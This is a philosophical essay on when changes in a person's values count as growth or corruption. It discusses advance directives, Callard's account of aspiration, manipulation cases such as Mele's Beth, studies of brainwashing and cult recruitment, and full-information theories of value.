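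Dresser's evidence about prediction is a strong reason to doubt a directive from someone who refused treatment because they expected to be miserable, but a weaker one if they expected to be happy and still did not want their life to end that way. Bae reports that the imagined Margo thinks a worthwhile life needs self-awareness, and cheerful afternoons with a magazine would not refute that judgement. But the woman enjoying the magazine is the one who would die of pneumonia if the directive were followed. She may be unable to cancel it and still have a strong interest in going on living, so even if Dworkin is right about who has authority, he needs a further argument that authority outweighs her interest.

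Dworkin also assumes that Margo is the same person throughout, and he admits that many of his conclusions would fail if she were not. The idea of successive selves helped the young nobleman hold his wife to her promise, but in Margo's case it would mean that her earlier self was giving orders about someone else's death.

Dementia is a poor model for most changes of value, because Margo forgot her old values rather than reconsidering them. Dworkin suggests that a patient may have lost the capacity for autonomy if their choices contradict one another, reflect no coherent character, or "perhaps even" break radically with their previous life. The last test would be dangerous to use more widely. Mira's concern for strangers was a radical break of this kind, and her old community could have used it to argue that she was no longer competent.

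### Binding the next generation

In a letter to James Madison of 6 September 1789, Thomas Jefferson asked whether one generation has a right to bind another. He answered that "the earth belongs in usufruct to the living", meaning they may use it but do not own it outright, and that the dead have no rights over it. He calculated that a generation lasts nineteen years. According to a Coursera course on the letter, he concluded that laws and even constitutions should be rewritten that often, and Madison thought this wildly impractical.

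Madison also had an argument of principle. The Federalist Society's *The Earth Belongs to the Living* summarises it as the claim that improvements made by the dead, including the Constitution, create a debt for the living who benefit from them. This is close to Pettigrew's principle about past sacrifices, and it has the same limits. Americans may owe something to the people who built their institutions, but they can be grateful and still change those institutions. Jefferson's case also differs from the nobleman's because it involves no earlier self. The living never agreed to the old constitution, whereas the nobleman did once choose to give away his land.

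Jon Elster's *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979) studied precommitment, in which people restrict their own future choices, as Ulysses did when he had his sailors tie him to the mast. Defenders of entrenched rights often say that a nation does the same when its constitution puts some laws beyond the reach of an ordinary majority. In *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), Elster became much more doubtful about the comparison, because the people who write constitutions are often trying to bind others.

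Jeremy Waldron raised another objection in *Law and Disagreement* (1999). Ulysses knew that the song would overwhelm his judgement, while citizens who want to change a constitution may have thought about it carefully and reached a different view. Waldron imagines a woman who settles on one view of God after long doubt, locks up her theology books and gives a friend the key. Later she has serious doubts again and asks for the key back. If the friend refuses, he is taking one side in an argument she is having with herself, rather than protecting her from impaired judgement.

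### Impairment and changes of mind

An earlier self has a much better claim to guard against impairment than to forbid a change of mind. The younger Tomas could have protected his ability to judge by asking his sister to visit every month, and to get him away for a week if he was no longer sleeping or seemed afraid to disagree with anyone. If he was well after that week and still preferred the circle, she would have done nothing more. He would have had a much weaker claim to ask her to make sure, by whatever means, that he never stopped giving money to strangers, because he would have been trying to settle in advance what he would later judge.

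But people can describe a change of mind as an impairment. Mira's community could have asked her to promise to stop reading if books began to cloud her loyalty. So the signs of impairment should be ones that people with different values can recognise, such as exhaustion, confusion or fear. Losing the earlier value should not count as a sign. Manipulation may also belong on the list, if we can identify it without first rejecting the values it produces.

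Some cases will remain difficult. The prospect of wealth may have biased the nobleman, but he can still reason, and he may have got better at it. His wife could refuse to act for a year, make him hear from the peasants, and ask whether he would accept his new argument from a neighbour who wanted to keep an estate. If he still wanted the land after that, she could no longer say she was protecting him from a lapse, though she could still refuse for the peasants' sake.

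## Can someone rationally acquire values they do not yet hold?

Unlike the young nobleman, who feared that his values would change, some people want theirs to change and work at it for years. Jane, for example, is taking a music appreciation class and hopes to love classical music one day. It still bores her, so she promises herself chocolate if she listens a bit longer. The example comes from the philosopher Agnes Callard's book *Aspiration* (2018), and the name Jane comes from Katsafanas (2019), *Review of Agnes Callard, Aspiration*.

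Jane's reason for trying to love music is hard to identify. If she wants to love music because it would help her relax, her reason comes from a value she already holds, and she seems to have found a new way to relax rather than a new value. If nothing she now cares about supports the project, she has no more reason to try to love music than to try to love the sound of traffic. Ullmann-Margalit thought that people cannot resolve this problem when they make big decisions, because any reason for choosing belongs either to the old personality or to the new one.

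Callard (2017), in *Liberal Education and the Possibility of Valuational Progress*, argues that people can rationally acquire a new value by gradually working toward it. She calls this effort aspiration.

### Learning to love music

Aspiration is possible because someone can hold part of a value. Following the philosopher Samuel Scheffler, Callard says that people who value opera believe it is good, respond to it emotionally, see it as giving them reasons to act, and regard these attitudes as warranted. Callard herself only believes that opera is good, so her friends would be baffled if she went to Germany to hear it. Jane is somewhere in between, since she believes that music is good and is trying to acquire the other attitudes.

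Jane also differs from Brad, a classmate who only wants a good grade. She wants one too, but unlike Brad, she would turn down a shortcut that brought her no closer to appreciating music. Brad's project fits what Callard calls ambition, the pursuit of something one already values. Rosen (2019), in *Matt Rosen ’20 reviews a recent book through a philosophical lens*, illustrates the difference with the wish to write a novel. People with an ambition to write one already value doing so, while an aspirant has only begun to see why it might be worth doing.

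Callard also distinguishes aspiration from self-cultivation, in which people change themselves to suit values they already have. She was a vegetarian until she visited relatives in Hungary, who kept cooking meat for her. She valued being a good guest and thought a good guest enjoys the food, so she set out to like meat. She had no such settled value to guide her when she began a doctorate in classics. She translated thousands of pages of Greek and Latin, and if anyone had asked her why, she could have given only a vague answer about a fulfilling life.

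Jane's reason for listening is similarly hard to state. If she says she listens because music is valuable in itself, she claims to love it more than she does. If she says she wants a good grade, she sounds like Brad. In a passage Katsafanas quotes, Callard says Jane has a single reason with two faces, one that appeals to the person she is now and one that reflects the person she is trying to become. Callard calls this a proleptic reason, one that someone acts on while knowing that their grasp of it is incomplete. It is a reason to study music in particular, and Callard thinks Paul's appeal to revelation cannot be this specific.

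Jane therefore judges what she does now by the standards of the person she is trying to become. If she falls asleep during a slow movement, she may not mind by her present standards, but she counts it as a failure because the music lover she hopes to become would have stayed awake. In Phi Beta Kappa's *Lebowitz Award Winners on How We Reason in Moments of Transformation*, a podcast conversation with Paul, Callard says that aspirants want to judge themselves from this later point of view because their present standards may be too easy to satisfy. Callard (2016) adds in *Proleptic Reasons* that nobody could derive the aspirant's reason to change from her current desires by sound reasoning. If Callard is right, the younger Mira could have had a reason to become someone who cares about strangers, even though doing so went against her own values.

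Katsafanas doubts that we need a new kind of reason to explain how people acquire values. He used to hate running, but he liked being outside and having time to clear his head. As he ran more, it became easier, and he discovered new pleasures in it, such as control over his own fatigue. Eventually he loved running itself. He had ordinary reasons to run throughout, though those reasons changed. Wolfson (2024), in *Eros, Interest, and Partiality*, similarly objects that Callard's student hardly seems to want music at all. If Jane already has some acquaintance with what she is after, he thinks, that acquaintance can motivate her, and no special explanation is needed.

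They may be right that the term "proleptic" adds little. But the simpler explanation fits Tomas just as well. He liked the company on the first evening, so he had reason to come back, and by the fiftieth he had found more to like. Each step was as reasonable as the runner's, so a change can be rational at every step and still make someone's values worse.

### Changing course on the way

Callard thinks that Paul's picture of choosing parenthood overemphasizes the moment of decision. Thomason (2019) explains in *Review of Agnes Callard's "Aspiration"* that people who are thinking of having children imagine it, read about it, and watch other people's children with new interest. By the time they say "let's go for it", they have already begun to change, and they will still have a lot of changing to do.

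A long process also gives people chances to stop or change direction. Callard went to college intending to study physics, switched to classics, and later left her classics doctorate for philosophy. She says that aspirants know they may end up with nothing. Jane can drop her music class after a term. She will have lost some evenings and learned that music may not be for her.

Paul is not persuaded. In the Phi Beta Kappa conversation, she and Callard agree that choosing whether to marry is very different from choosing between a new car and a holiday, because neither of those changes your values. Callard thinks people can choose rationally about marriage because they know that they don't know what they are doing, and so ask for advice. Paul accepts that it is rational to do your best with little information, but she thinks people fool themselves if they believe they have assessed the life ahead.

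Paul's worry is strongest when the change is not gradual, as with having a child, which people cannot try temporarily first. It is weaker for music, friendship or concern for strangers, where people can learn from the early stages whether to continue.

But the person who decides whether to continue has already partly changed. After a year of classes, Jane judges music with a taste that the classes have shaped. Tomas might have caught himself thinking about a famine during a meeting of the circle, treated it as a lapse, and tried harder to attend to his friends. To him, this would have felt just like Jane's efforts to stay awake felt to her. Aspirants can correct their failures to live up to a value without ever asking whether the value is worth having.

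### Reasons made by commitment

Chang (2015), in *Transformative Choices*, gives people an even more active part in changing themselves. Chang thinks the choice itself can transform someone, before the experience that follows it. In one of her examples, a Hollywood plastic surgeon gives up her luxurious life to volunteer as a doctor in a war zone. By committing herself to this work, the surgeon gives herself a new reason to do it, and she may become a different person before she leaves home.

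If commitments can create reasons, it can seem that people could justify anything by committing themselves to it. Chang mentions an example Jerry Cohen used against a similar view of Christine Korsgaard's, in which a Mafioso gives himself a reason to shoot off his enemy's kneecaps simply by choosing to. Chang replies that our power to create reasons has limits. In her other writings, the main limit is that a commitment can create reasons only where a person's other reasons leave the choice open. The Mafioso's other reasons don't leave it open, because his enemy has a strong claim not to be shot.

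Callard and Chang both think people can change their own values, but they disagree about what the effort does. For Callard, Jane is trying to see a value in music that she hopes is already there. She could be wrong, and deciding to love music would not make it worth loving. For Chang, the surgeon may have had two worthwhile lives open to her, and her commitment made one of them her own.

Chang's view explains part of what happened to Tomas. After two years he has reasons to sit with a sick member of the circle that don't apply to a sick stranger, and commitment is a plausible source of those reasons. It is much less clear how committing himself to some people could cancel his reasons to help others.

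### The recruit

Imagine a young woman who meets the members of a small sect. They seem calmer and kinder than anyone she knows, and she can't say what they have that she lacks. She starts going to their lessons, partly for the free dinners and partly because she wants to become like them. When the teaching sounds like nonsense, she assumes she doesn't understand it yet. She is ashamed of her doubts and often asks the leader whether she is making progress.

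Nearly everything Callard says about how aspirants feel is true of this recruit. Her reason for going reflects both what she values now and what she hopes to value later. She judges herself by the standards of the member she hopes to become. Callard describes aspirants as needy, self-critical and vulnerable to other people's judgments of them, and a dishonest leader would find all of these traits useful.

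Callard answers that people can aspire only to what is good. According to Thomason, Callard argues that a would-be gangster is merely ambitious, because he wants power and money, which he already values, and being a gangster has no further value for him to discover. Likewise, if the sect has nothing worth valuing, the recruit was never an aspirant. In her 2017 essay, Callard assumes that all the changes she discusses are for the better.

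Thomason suspects that this makes Callard's list of goods too moral. Lemmy Kilmister wanted his band Motörhead to be the dirtiest rock and roll band in the world. The band could work towards that for years by turning up their amplifiers and practising until they played faster, and Thomason thinks there may be some good in it, even though it is hard to say what. The argument about the gangster also doesn't apply very well to the recruit, because she isn't after power or money. In any case, the requirement can't help her decide whether to stay, because she can't yet tell whether she meets it.

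It would be more useful for the recruit to ask whether she could find out that there is nothing to learn. Callard admits that an aspirant may be pursuing an illusion, and Wolfson suggests that Callard's own theory may have been a long effort towards one. But an aspirant who fails can always blame herself. If music still bores Jane after ten years, perhaps she has a poor ear. The leader of the sect can explain every disappointment this way, so the recruit should ask him early on what would show that he was wrong. She also has to notice her own disappointment, which may be difficult. Thomason describes someone in a yoga class who can't tell whether she feels relaxed or is only telling herself so. If everyone else in the sect reports bliss, the recruit will be tempted to report it too.

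Even people who honestly check whether their values disappoint them would miss some bad ones, because they can learn to love worthless things. A gambler who spends years at slot machines may come to enjoy them sincerely and feel no disappointment.

Callard thinks college students fall between small children and shoppers. Parents and schoolteachers can decide what small children should learn without the children understanding why, while a shopper knows what she wants before she enters the shop. College students, in her view, need much more help than the shopper but have to judge for themselves what is worth caring about. Callard's best teacher used to listen to her intently and then say, "Another sentence", and Callard would find to her surprise that she had one. The same teacher gave up teaching a book when she knew it too well to be curious about what other people would say.

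If the leader of the sect settles every doubt for the recruit, he has taken over this work. Her change is not her own doing, so by Callard's definition it isn't aspiration, and we can reach this conclusion without first judging the sect's values. But a subtler leader could pass this test by asking the recruit to say more and smiling only at the answers he wants. Some good teachers are also strict. A violin teacher who won't argue with beginners about how to hold the bow is probably saving them trouble. It would be more worrying if her pupils still couldn't argue with her after ten years, or if none of them had ever changed her mind.

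The recruit can also ask what would happen if she left. Callard points out that universities offer many subjects, a life outside class, and professors who are experts without being substitute parents. When Callard gave up physics, she did not have to start college again. Someone who loses faith in a sect may lose her teachers, friends and home at once, which gives her a strong motive to avoid examining her doubts. Callard mentions these features of universities to explain how students can aspire before they know what they are aspiring to, so using them to tell good aspiration from bad goes beyond her argument. Worthwhile projects, such as raising children, can also be hard to leave.

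A sect could tolerate doubt, help people leave, and still teach something worthless. Suppose the recruit stays freely and learns to love counting the hairs on a sacred goat. Callard would have to say that she was not aspiring, because counting them has no value. Most of us would agree that it has none, but we would be relying on our own view of what is valuable, and we could not use the idea of aspiration to defend that view to someone who loves the counting.

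### Mira and Tomas as aspirants

Neither Mira nor Tomas ever decided to change, but they could still have been aspiring. In a passage that Thomason quotes, Callard says that people often find they have been aspiring for a while without having decided to. Mira might have started reading because she was bored, and noticed that some authors wrote about strangers with a tenderness she kept for her cousins. She could not have said what they saw in strangers, but she wanted to see it too. Tomas might have noticed that the members of the circle listened to one another as nobody had listened to him, and wanted to be able to listen that way.

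Callard cannot dismiss Tomas as easily as the gangster, because close friendship is at least as good a candidate for a real value as classical music. On this telling, Tomas is rather like Sheila, one of Callard's own examples of an aspirant, who has a full life on her own but starts dating because she senses that she is missing something.

But Tomas changed in two ways. He came to care about the members of the circle, and he stopped caring about everyone else. If he aspired only to friendship, the loss of his old concern needs a separate explanation. It may have been drift, or he may have concluded that his new value required him to give up the old one, which Callard would call self-cultivation. In either case, he could have grown as a friend while losing something he should have kept. If the others would have remained his friends even if he had gone on sending money to famine relief, the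 friendship did not require the loss.

Tomas could reply that he always wanted undivided devotion rather than ordinary friendship, and that nobody can be devoted only to a few people while also caring about strangers. Mira gave up an exclusive loyalty too. To show that Tomas made the worse exchange, we would have to argue that undivided devotion is not worth what he gave up for it, and Callard's theory contains no premise for that argument.

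## When is a change of values the result of manipulation?

Even if nobody can show that Tomas's devotion to the circle is worth less than what he gave up for it, something may be wrong with how he acquired it. The other members may have manipulated him. Much of the philosophical work on manipulation belongs to a debate about moral responsibility, specifically whether people deserve praise or blame for acting on values that someone secretly gave them. Whether the change of values was legitimate is a slightly different question, but many of the arguments apply to both.

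### Frankfurt and the case of Beth

In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), Harry Frankfurt distinguished wanting something from wanting to be moved by that want. An addict may crave a drug but wish that the craving would not move him to act. If he takes the drug anyway, he does not have the will he wants. On this view, roughly, a desire is a person's own if it is supported by their attitudes towards their own desires, called higher-order attitudes. Frankfurt revised the view several times, partly because a higher-order desire seems to need the support of yet another one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Personal Autonomy*, he eventually appealed to people's satisfaction with their motives, meaning that they feel no restlessness or resistance towards those motives.

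On Frankfurt's view, it doesn't matter where a value came from. McKenna (2012), in *Moral Responsibility, Manipulation Arguments, and History*, quotes his reply to the suggestion that a manipulator could give someone a whole new character. Frankfurt accepts that the person would be responsible for what they did next. He argues that circumstances beyond our control shape all of us, and that it makes no difference whether those circumstances include somebody's plan. He writes, "The fact that someone is a pig warrants treating him like a pig," but makes an exception for someone who is a pig against his will.

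Alfred Mele invented a case to challenge this view. Ann is a philosopher who works twelve hours a day, seven days a week, and enjoys almost all of it. Her colleague Beth is just as talented but values many things above philosophy, for reasons she has thought about for years. Their dean wants Beth to be more like Ann but can't persuade her. So he hires psychologists to find out what drives Ann, and brainwashers who secretly erase Beth's competing values and give her Ann's. Beth is surprised that she now loves her work and that her social life bores her. She decides that her old life must have gone stale without her noticing. When she examines her new values carefully, they fully support her new life.

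Beth easily passes Frankfurt's test, as do Mira and Tomas. Beth wants to work, is glad that she wants to, and feels no resistance. Ann has the same values and attitudes, and nobody thinks there is anything wrong with how she got them. So if Beth's change was illegitimate, the reason must lie in her history. Beth also reflected honestly and concluded that she changed because her old life had gone stale, but that explanation is false. Mira and Tomas explain their own changes in much the same way, and they might say the same things if someone had tampered with them.

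### Two historical conditions

In 1991 John Christman proposed a historical condition, a requirement on how a person acquired a desire. Mele (1993), in *History and Personal Autonomy*, quotes its three parts. In slightly simpler words, a person is autonomous relative to a desire if:

1. they did not resist its development when they attended to that process, or would not have resisted if they had attended to it;
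2. their lack of resistance did not, or would not, result from anything that inhibits self-reflection;
3. the self-reflection involved is at least minimally rational and free of self-deception.

Christman (1993), in *Defending Historical Autonomy*, adds that the condition should also apply to values, character traits and other psychological states.

Beth would certainly have resisted if she had caught the brainwashers at the start. But suppose she only learns about the procedure a month later, from a recording. She may dislike the method and still be delighted that someone used it, because she now has Ann's values. Her reflection is as rational as Ann's, and she isn't deceiving herself. To exclude her new values, Christman has to ask how Beth would have responded while she still had her old ones.

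That creates a problem in Mira's case. If she had noticed after six months that her reading was making her less loyal, she might have put the books away. She would then have resisted the development of her new concern, so the condition would count against that concern. Christman could say that she would have been resisting the new value rather than the way it was developing. But people often judge a method by where it leads, so it may be hard to say which she would have been resisting.

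Christman admits that the hypothetical part of the test is troublesome, because accidents could affect whether someone would have resisted. He also points out that people can love a trait but hate how they got it, as a pianist may love being able to play but hate what her old teacher put her through. *Autonomous by default* (Quante 2012) examines a later version of Christman's theory, which asks whether a person would feel alienated from the trait itself after reflecting on its history. The pianist passes this test, but Beth may pass it too after watching the recording.

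Mele focuses on the abilities people use to assess their values. He is especially interested in values that a person cannot drop at will, which he calls unsheddable. According to McKenna's summary, Mele holds that people do not act freely when they act on unsheddable values they acquired by coercive means that bypassed their ability to assess, endorse and sustain those values.

Mele (2025), in *Moral Responsibility*, argues for a narrower condition under which a manipulated person is not responsible for an action. The person was responsible for long-standing values that ruled out even a desire to do it. Manipulators then suddenly and radically changed those values without the person's consent, making the action attractive. Afterwards, the person either could not choose otherwise, in the sense in which Martin Luther said he could do no other, or could choose otherwise only because of other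 values the manipulators supplied.

This description could fit Beth, who had worked hard on her old values. It doesn't fit Tomas, because nothing happened to him suddenly. Mele claims only that these conditions are enough to remove responsibility, so he leaves room for slower kinds of manipulation. If we say that the circle's attention bypassed Tomas's judgement because he never decided to let it move him, we would have to say the same of the descriptions of strangers' grief that moved Mira. If feelings sometimes help people notice what matters, an influence that works through feeling doesn't always bypass their ability to assess values. Defenders of the bypassing condition then have to say which feelings help people judge and which get in the way.

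Some manipulation stops people from criticising their new values later. Suppose the members had taught Tomas that wanting an outsider's opinion is a sign of coldness. He still reasons well about most things, but he feels too ashamed to finish a thought about leaving. Under Christman's second requirement, Tomas's lack of resistance doesn't count in the value's favour, because the shame inhibits his self-reflection.

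Mele's condition works less well when the damage comes after the change. Tomas might have been convinced by an honest argument and then asked the others to make sure he never doubted it again. They would have bypassed nothing when he acquired the value, and he would have agreed to what they did next. But if the argument contained a mistake, he could no longer find it.

### Children and people without a past

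Parents give children their first values before the children can assess them, so the parents have little ability to assess values to bypass. This makes it hard to say what separates a normal upbringing from a sinister one. The philosopher Robert Kane, whom McKenna quotes, discusses B. F. Skinner's novel *Walden Two*, in which the founder of a community conditions its members from childhood to want only what they can have. Their adaptive preferences are part of his plan. The members are wholehearted and content, but Kane thinks they still lack free will in a deeper sense, because other people created their purposes.

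The citizens of Walden Two never had older values that someone erased, so Mele's narrow condition does not apply to them. They might also satisfy Christman's condition, since they would probably approve of the conditioning if they learned about it. A better objection to the founder might be that he left the citizens without the means to question him, rather than that he shaped their purposes, which ordinary parents also do. Parents who teach a child to ask for reasons give her a way to reject other things they taught her.

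Mira's original loyalty also came from her upbringing. If her community punished children for asking about outsiders, her old values may have a worse history than her new ones. A historical condition should not count values as a person's own just because they came first.

Mele thinks that manipulation can excuse even a child who is barely old enough to be responsible for anything. In his example, manipulators give Mickey, a very nice little boy, a nasty child's values overnight, and in the morning Mickey gleefully does something unkind. Mele thinks it would be unfair to blame him, because Mickey had begun to learn from the consequences of his actions and would probably not have been unkind without the manipulators. Mele quotes McKenna's opposing view that a child's first values are a matter of luck, however the child gets them.

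McKenna also imagines a person with no past, Suzie Instant, whom a god creates as a healthy thirty-year-old with a lifetime of false memories. She believes she formed her values through years of effort. The same god creates Suzie Normal as a single cell and leaves her to grow up, and at thirty she is exactly like Suzie Instant. McKenna finds it arbitrary to hold Suzie Normal responsible for acting on her values but not Suzie Instant. Yet Beth could be in the same psychological state as either of them. If we excuse Beth because her values simply appeared in her, it seems we should excuse Suzie Instant too.

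Mele can treat Beth and Suzie Instant differently, because his condition excludes a certain kind of history and Suzie Instant has no history. He says he is agnostic about whether someone like her would be responsible. But if the two do differ, a plausible explanation is that someone destroyed Beth's earlier values, which she had spent years thinking about. The explanation cannot be that Beth didn't build her new values herself, since Suzie Instant didn't build hers either.

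### In defence of Frankfurt

McKenna does not commit himself to Frankfurt's view, but he offers its defenders several replies to the case of Beth. Ann became industrious by her own efforts, so she may be responsible for more than Beth is, but both could be fully responsible for the work they do now. McKenna also suggests, following Nomy Arpaly, that people may confuse the wrong the dean did to Beth with a lack of freedom on her part. And if Beth insulted your child or cheated you out of money, resenting her might not seem misplaced, because she would understand as well as Ann does why she shouldn't have done it. You might still go easy on her out of sympathy, but people can deserve blame that we have good reason not to express.

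These replies may be right about responsibility, but they don't answer the complaint that the dean wronged Beth. Someone who accepts the replies can say that Beth's new values are now entirely hers and still hold that the dean replaced her old ones illegitimately. The change would then count as corruption under the definition used here.

Matheson (2018), in *The Threat from Manipulation Arguments*, objects on different grounds that a ban on bypassing is ad hoc, because philosophers adopt it only to get the verdict they want about manipulated people. He adds that a force with no intentions could control someone as manipulators do, and that the person would still seem not to be responsible. For example, if lightning struck Beth and left her with Ann's values, she would have lost just as much as if someone had manipulated her.

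Tomas's friends may also have meant well. A group can narrow a person's concern without anyone planning it, because people are warmer to him when he talks about the group. So even if his friends didn't manipulate him, his own judgement may have had little to do with the change.

### Would it have worked for anything?

The hypnotist who made the younger Mira care about strangers could presumably have made her care about stamps instead. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith considers a test based on this idea, under which a method of persuasion is suspect if it would have worked whatever view it was used to promote. If a speaker could convince you of anything, his convincing you is no evidence that he is right. Carlsmith notes that this reason for the test assumes there is an independent truth about values, which subjectivists deny.

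The test flags some innocent changes. People become attached to the town and family they grow up in, and most would have become attached to different ones if they had grown up with those instead. We might reply that people who love their home town rarely think they have discovered that it is better than other towns, so they have no reason to be embarrassed on learning that they could have loved another. It would be more worrying if the same upbringing could have convinced them that any town was the best in the world.

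Tomas could have become just as fond of other people if they had invited him first, and that doesn't count against his friendships. But he also believes that he owes strangers nothing. If the same evenings with a different group would have convinced him that he owed strangers everything, he has reason to doubt that the arguments persuaded him.

The test also misses cases. Carlsmith imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods or direct logical errors but regularly turns its readers into egoists. You think of yourself as an altruist, and you learn that the novel would turn you into an egoist too. The novel works because of its content, so a publisher could not swap in a message about kindness and expect the same effect. From one point of view the novel is brainwashing, and from another, which you would hold after reading it, the novel shows readers a more compelling way to live.

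Carlsmith uses the example in a wider argument about which kinds of reflection should have authority over our values. The example is also a problem for the other tests. The reader uses her own judgement and imagination throughout, and she may feel no wish to resist as she reads and be satisfied with her new values. Anyone certain that the novel corrupts her is probably relying on the belief that egoism is worse than altruism. The books that taught Mira to care about strangers look very much like this novel to her old community.

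We could ask the novel's readers, like Mira and Tomas, to explain the value they gave up, and give them an equally good novel on the other side. If they always side with whichever novel they read last, we have some reason to distrust the effect. If they understand both novels and still choose egoism, it is much harder to call reading the egoist novel an illegitimate process.

### Control over the process

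Nora Ammann proposes that a change in a person's values is more legitimate the more that person determines the process and can slow, stop or redirect it. She raises the issue in *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* because AI systems are increasingly able to affect how people's values change, and she wants to make sure they neither cause illegitimate changes nor prevent legitimate ones.

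Ammann gives three examples of people who come to love jazz. Because they all end up with the same value, that value cannot explain why we react to the cases differently. Daniel is an aspirant like Jane, and he comes to love jazz through weeks of attentive listening. Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses drugs and coercive psychological techniques to make its members love it. Finley has no particular view about jazz until a recommendation system starts showing them videos about it, and within weeks they are obsessed. Ammann thinks Daniel's change is largely legitimate and Elsa's largely illegitimate. Finley's is in between, because nobody coerced them, but they never set out to learn about jazz and the system may have encouraged compulsive watching.

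Tomas seems closer to Finley than to Elsa. He kept choosing to come back, though he never chose to stop caring about strangers. To judge how much control he had, we would need to know what happened to people who tried to slow down. If one member stayed away for a month and the others were happy to see her again, Tomas probably had some real control. If they treated her absence as a betrayal, he was less free to leave than he appeared.

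Ammann offers self-determination as a starting point rather than a complete account. The criterion seems to exclude some good changes, such as becoming a parent, which people can't stop halfway through. Ammann accepts that it would also forbid pressing a button that instantly made everyone peaceful, unless they could back out. The criterion also permits some changes that may be bad. The reader of the egoist novel can close it at any page, and if she keeps reading to find out what happens next, she has as much control as most readers do.

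### What studies of brainwashing found

Much of this debate relies on imaginary technology. Evidence on real attempts at brainwashing suggests that nobody has had anything like the dean's power over Beth. Garnett, in *Freedom and Indoctrination*, argues that we need a kind of freedom he calls social autonomy to understand what is wrong with ordinary indoctrination, and that it also explains the more fanciful cases.

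The psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton studied "thought reform" in Communist China by interviewing 25 Westerners, mostly former prisoners, and 15 Chinese intellectuals in Hong Kong in the mid-1950s. In *Thought Reform and the Psychology of Totalism* (1961), he described how jailers chained prisoners, kept them awake, and had their cellmates denounce them until they confessed to crimes such as spying. Lifton thought control over communication was the most basic feature of thought reform environments.

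Nearly all the prisoners confessed to something, but only a few of the Westerners still seemed converted after their release. This suggests that extreme pressure changes what people say much more reliably than it changes their values. The interviews are weaker evidence about the Chinese participants, who had left China. People whose new values lasted may have been more likely to stay, so Lifton would not have met them.

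In *The making of a Moonie*, the sociologist Eileen Barker studied the Unification Church, whose members were known as Moonies. The church relied on workshops rather than prisons, and many people believed it brainwashed its recruits. According to The Spectator (1984), Barker used questionnaires, interviewed both members and people who had nearly joined, and took part in workshops as an observer. She followed about 1,000 people who attended an overnight programme in 1979. Ninety per cent had no further involvement, 8% joined for more than a week, and fewer than 4% were still members in 1981.

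A study of the church's 21-day workshops, *Psychological induction into the large-group*, also found that most people left. Of the participants, 71% dropped out after the first two days, and only 9% eventually joined. Those who joined had weaker personal ties outside the group than those who dropped out later.

Some writers on cults find these numbers alarming. They point out that only about 1% of the people at Billy Graham's Christian rallies came forward at his invitation, and that those people went home to their families and jobs, while the Moonies' recruits became full-time missionaries. Some also think that the church's camp at Booneville, California, was much more effective than its other programmes, and Barker's average could hide such differences.

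The figures are strong evidence that the church had no irresistible technique, since most people resisted. But they don't show that the church never manipulated anyone. A swindler who fools only 4% of the people he writes to has still deceived those people. To find out whether the church manipulated the few who stayed, we would have to know what recruiters told them and what happened when they had doubts.

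The finding about outside ties raises a similar question about Tomas. If he had few close friends before he joined the circle, its members may have exploited his loneliness or simply relieved it. We could learn more by asking whether they welcomed or discouraged his other friendships.

### Good values from bad methods

Manipulation can also give people better values. In another of Mele's examples, manipulators replace the values of Mike, a little rascal, with Mickey's while Mike sleeps. The next day Mike is kind to a playmate he would otherwise have treated badly. Mele is strongly disinclined to hold Mike responsible for the kindness, so he would presumably give Mike no credit for it. But if kindness is better than nastiness, Mike's change is both growth and corruption, like the hypnotised Mira's.

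Discovering that a process was illegitimate does not tell us what to do about the values it produced. Suppose Beth learns what the dean did. If her friends hired the same brainwashers to change her back against her will, they would be manipulating her a second time, even though they would be restoring values she had once chosen with care. It would be better for her to read her old diaries, spend a few months with the people she used to love, and see whether anything from her old life appeals to her again. She has particular reason to do this because she has been judging her new life by values the dean picked for her.

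Mike's parents would have just as much reason to be angry with the people who changed their son. But they probably wouldn't encourage him to spend a few months with his old gang to see whether being nasty still appealed to him. They think he is better now, and they would need to defend that belief without appealing to how he changed.

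## Would a fully informed version of the person settle the matter?

Mike's parents might say that he would choose to be kind if he knew all the facts, including how his playmates feel when he hurts them and what friendships he can expect if he stays nasty. They would have in mind an imaginary Mike, since neither the rascal nor the kind boy knows all this. Full-information accounts generalise the idea by making a person's good or values depend on what the person would want if fully informed.

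Such accounts let subjectivists say that people can be wrong about their own values. The blog post *Why We Need to Idealize Ethics* (2006) points out that if nobody could be wrong about their own values, moral progress would be impossible and reflection would be pointless.

### An observer, a therapy and an adviser

In 1952 the philosopher Roderick Firth proposed that an act is right if an ideal observer would approve of it. The observer knows every non-moral fact, can vividly imagine how everyone involved feels, and is consistent. The observer also has no stake in the outcome and no special feelings for anyone, but is otherwise a normal human being. On this theory, a person grows morally when their judgements move closer to the observer's reactions.

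The observer feels no more for the members of Tomas's circle than for anyone else, but would not necessarily side with Mira. Someone without favourites can still approve of other people having them, as most of us approve of parents who put their own children first. If the observer did side with Mira, Tomas could ask why someone with no friends should judge what friends owe one another.

In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), Richard Brandt asks which of a person's desires would survive "cognitive psychotherapy", in which the person repeatedly and vividly pictures the relevant facts. Nobody may steer the result with praise, prestige or rewards. A man who recoils from manual work because his parents were ashamed of it might lose this aversion once he pictured the work clearly. On this view, someone's values would improve when they lost desires that the therapy would remove or gained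 desires that it would produce.

Tomas would have to read letters from famine survivors repeatedly, especially on days when he was deciding how to spend his money. His indifference would be irrational in Brandt's sense if his old concern returned, and rational if he still felt nothing. But people's reactions to vivid facts can be poor guides to what they should want. A patient who watches enough films of surgery may no longer want to have a tumour removed, and someone who learned a prejudice in early childhood might keep it no matter how many facts they were shown.

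Peter Railton, in *Moral Realism* (1986), turns the fully informed person into an adviser. Lonnie is travelling abroad, feels miserable, and craves milk. He doesn't know that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him worse. Railton imagines Lonnie-Plus, who has complete and vivid knowledge of Lonnie's body, history and circumstances, and reasons without error about how to get what he wants. We ask Lonnie-Plus what he would want to want if he were in Lonnie's place, and he chooses clear liquids. On Railton's account, the facts about Lonnie's body and surroundings make clear liquids good for him, and the adviser's choice reflects those facts.

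On this theory, a person's wants improve when they move closer to what the adviser would choose, and Railton thinks this often happens without much reflection. Lonnie drinks the milk and feels worse, then happens to buy some 7-Up and feels better. After a few more trips he wants clear drinks whenever he is ill. A student who expected to become a mathematician takes courses in both mathematics and philosophy and comes to prefer philosophy, which suits him better. Railton also mentions a factory worker who becomes a manager and finds himself less inclined to respond to grievances than he once wanted managers to be. His wants may fit his new position well, but his old workmates could reasonably say that the job has corrupted him.

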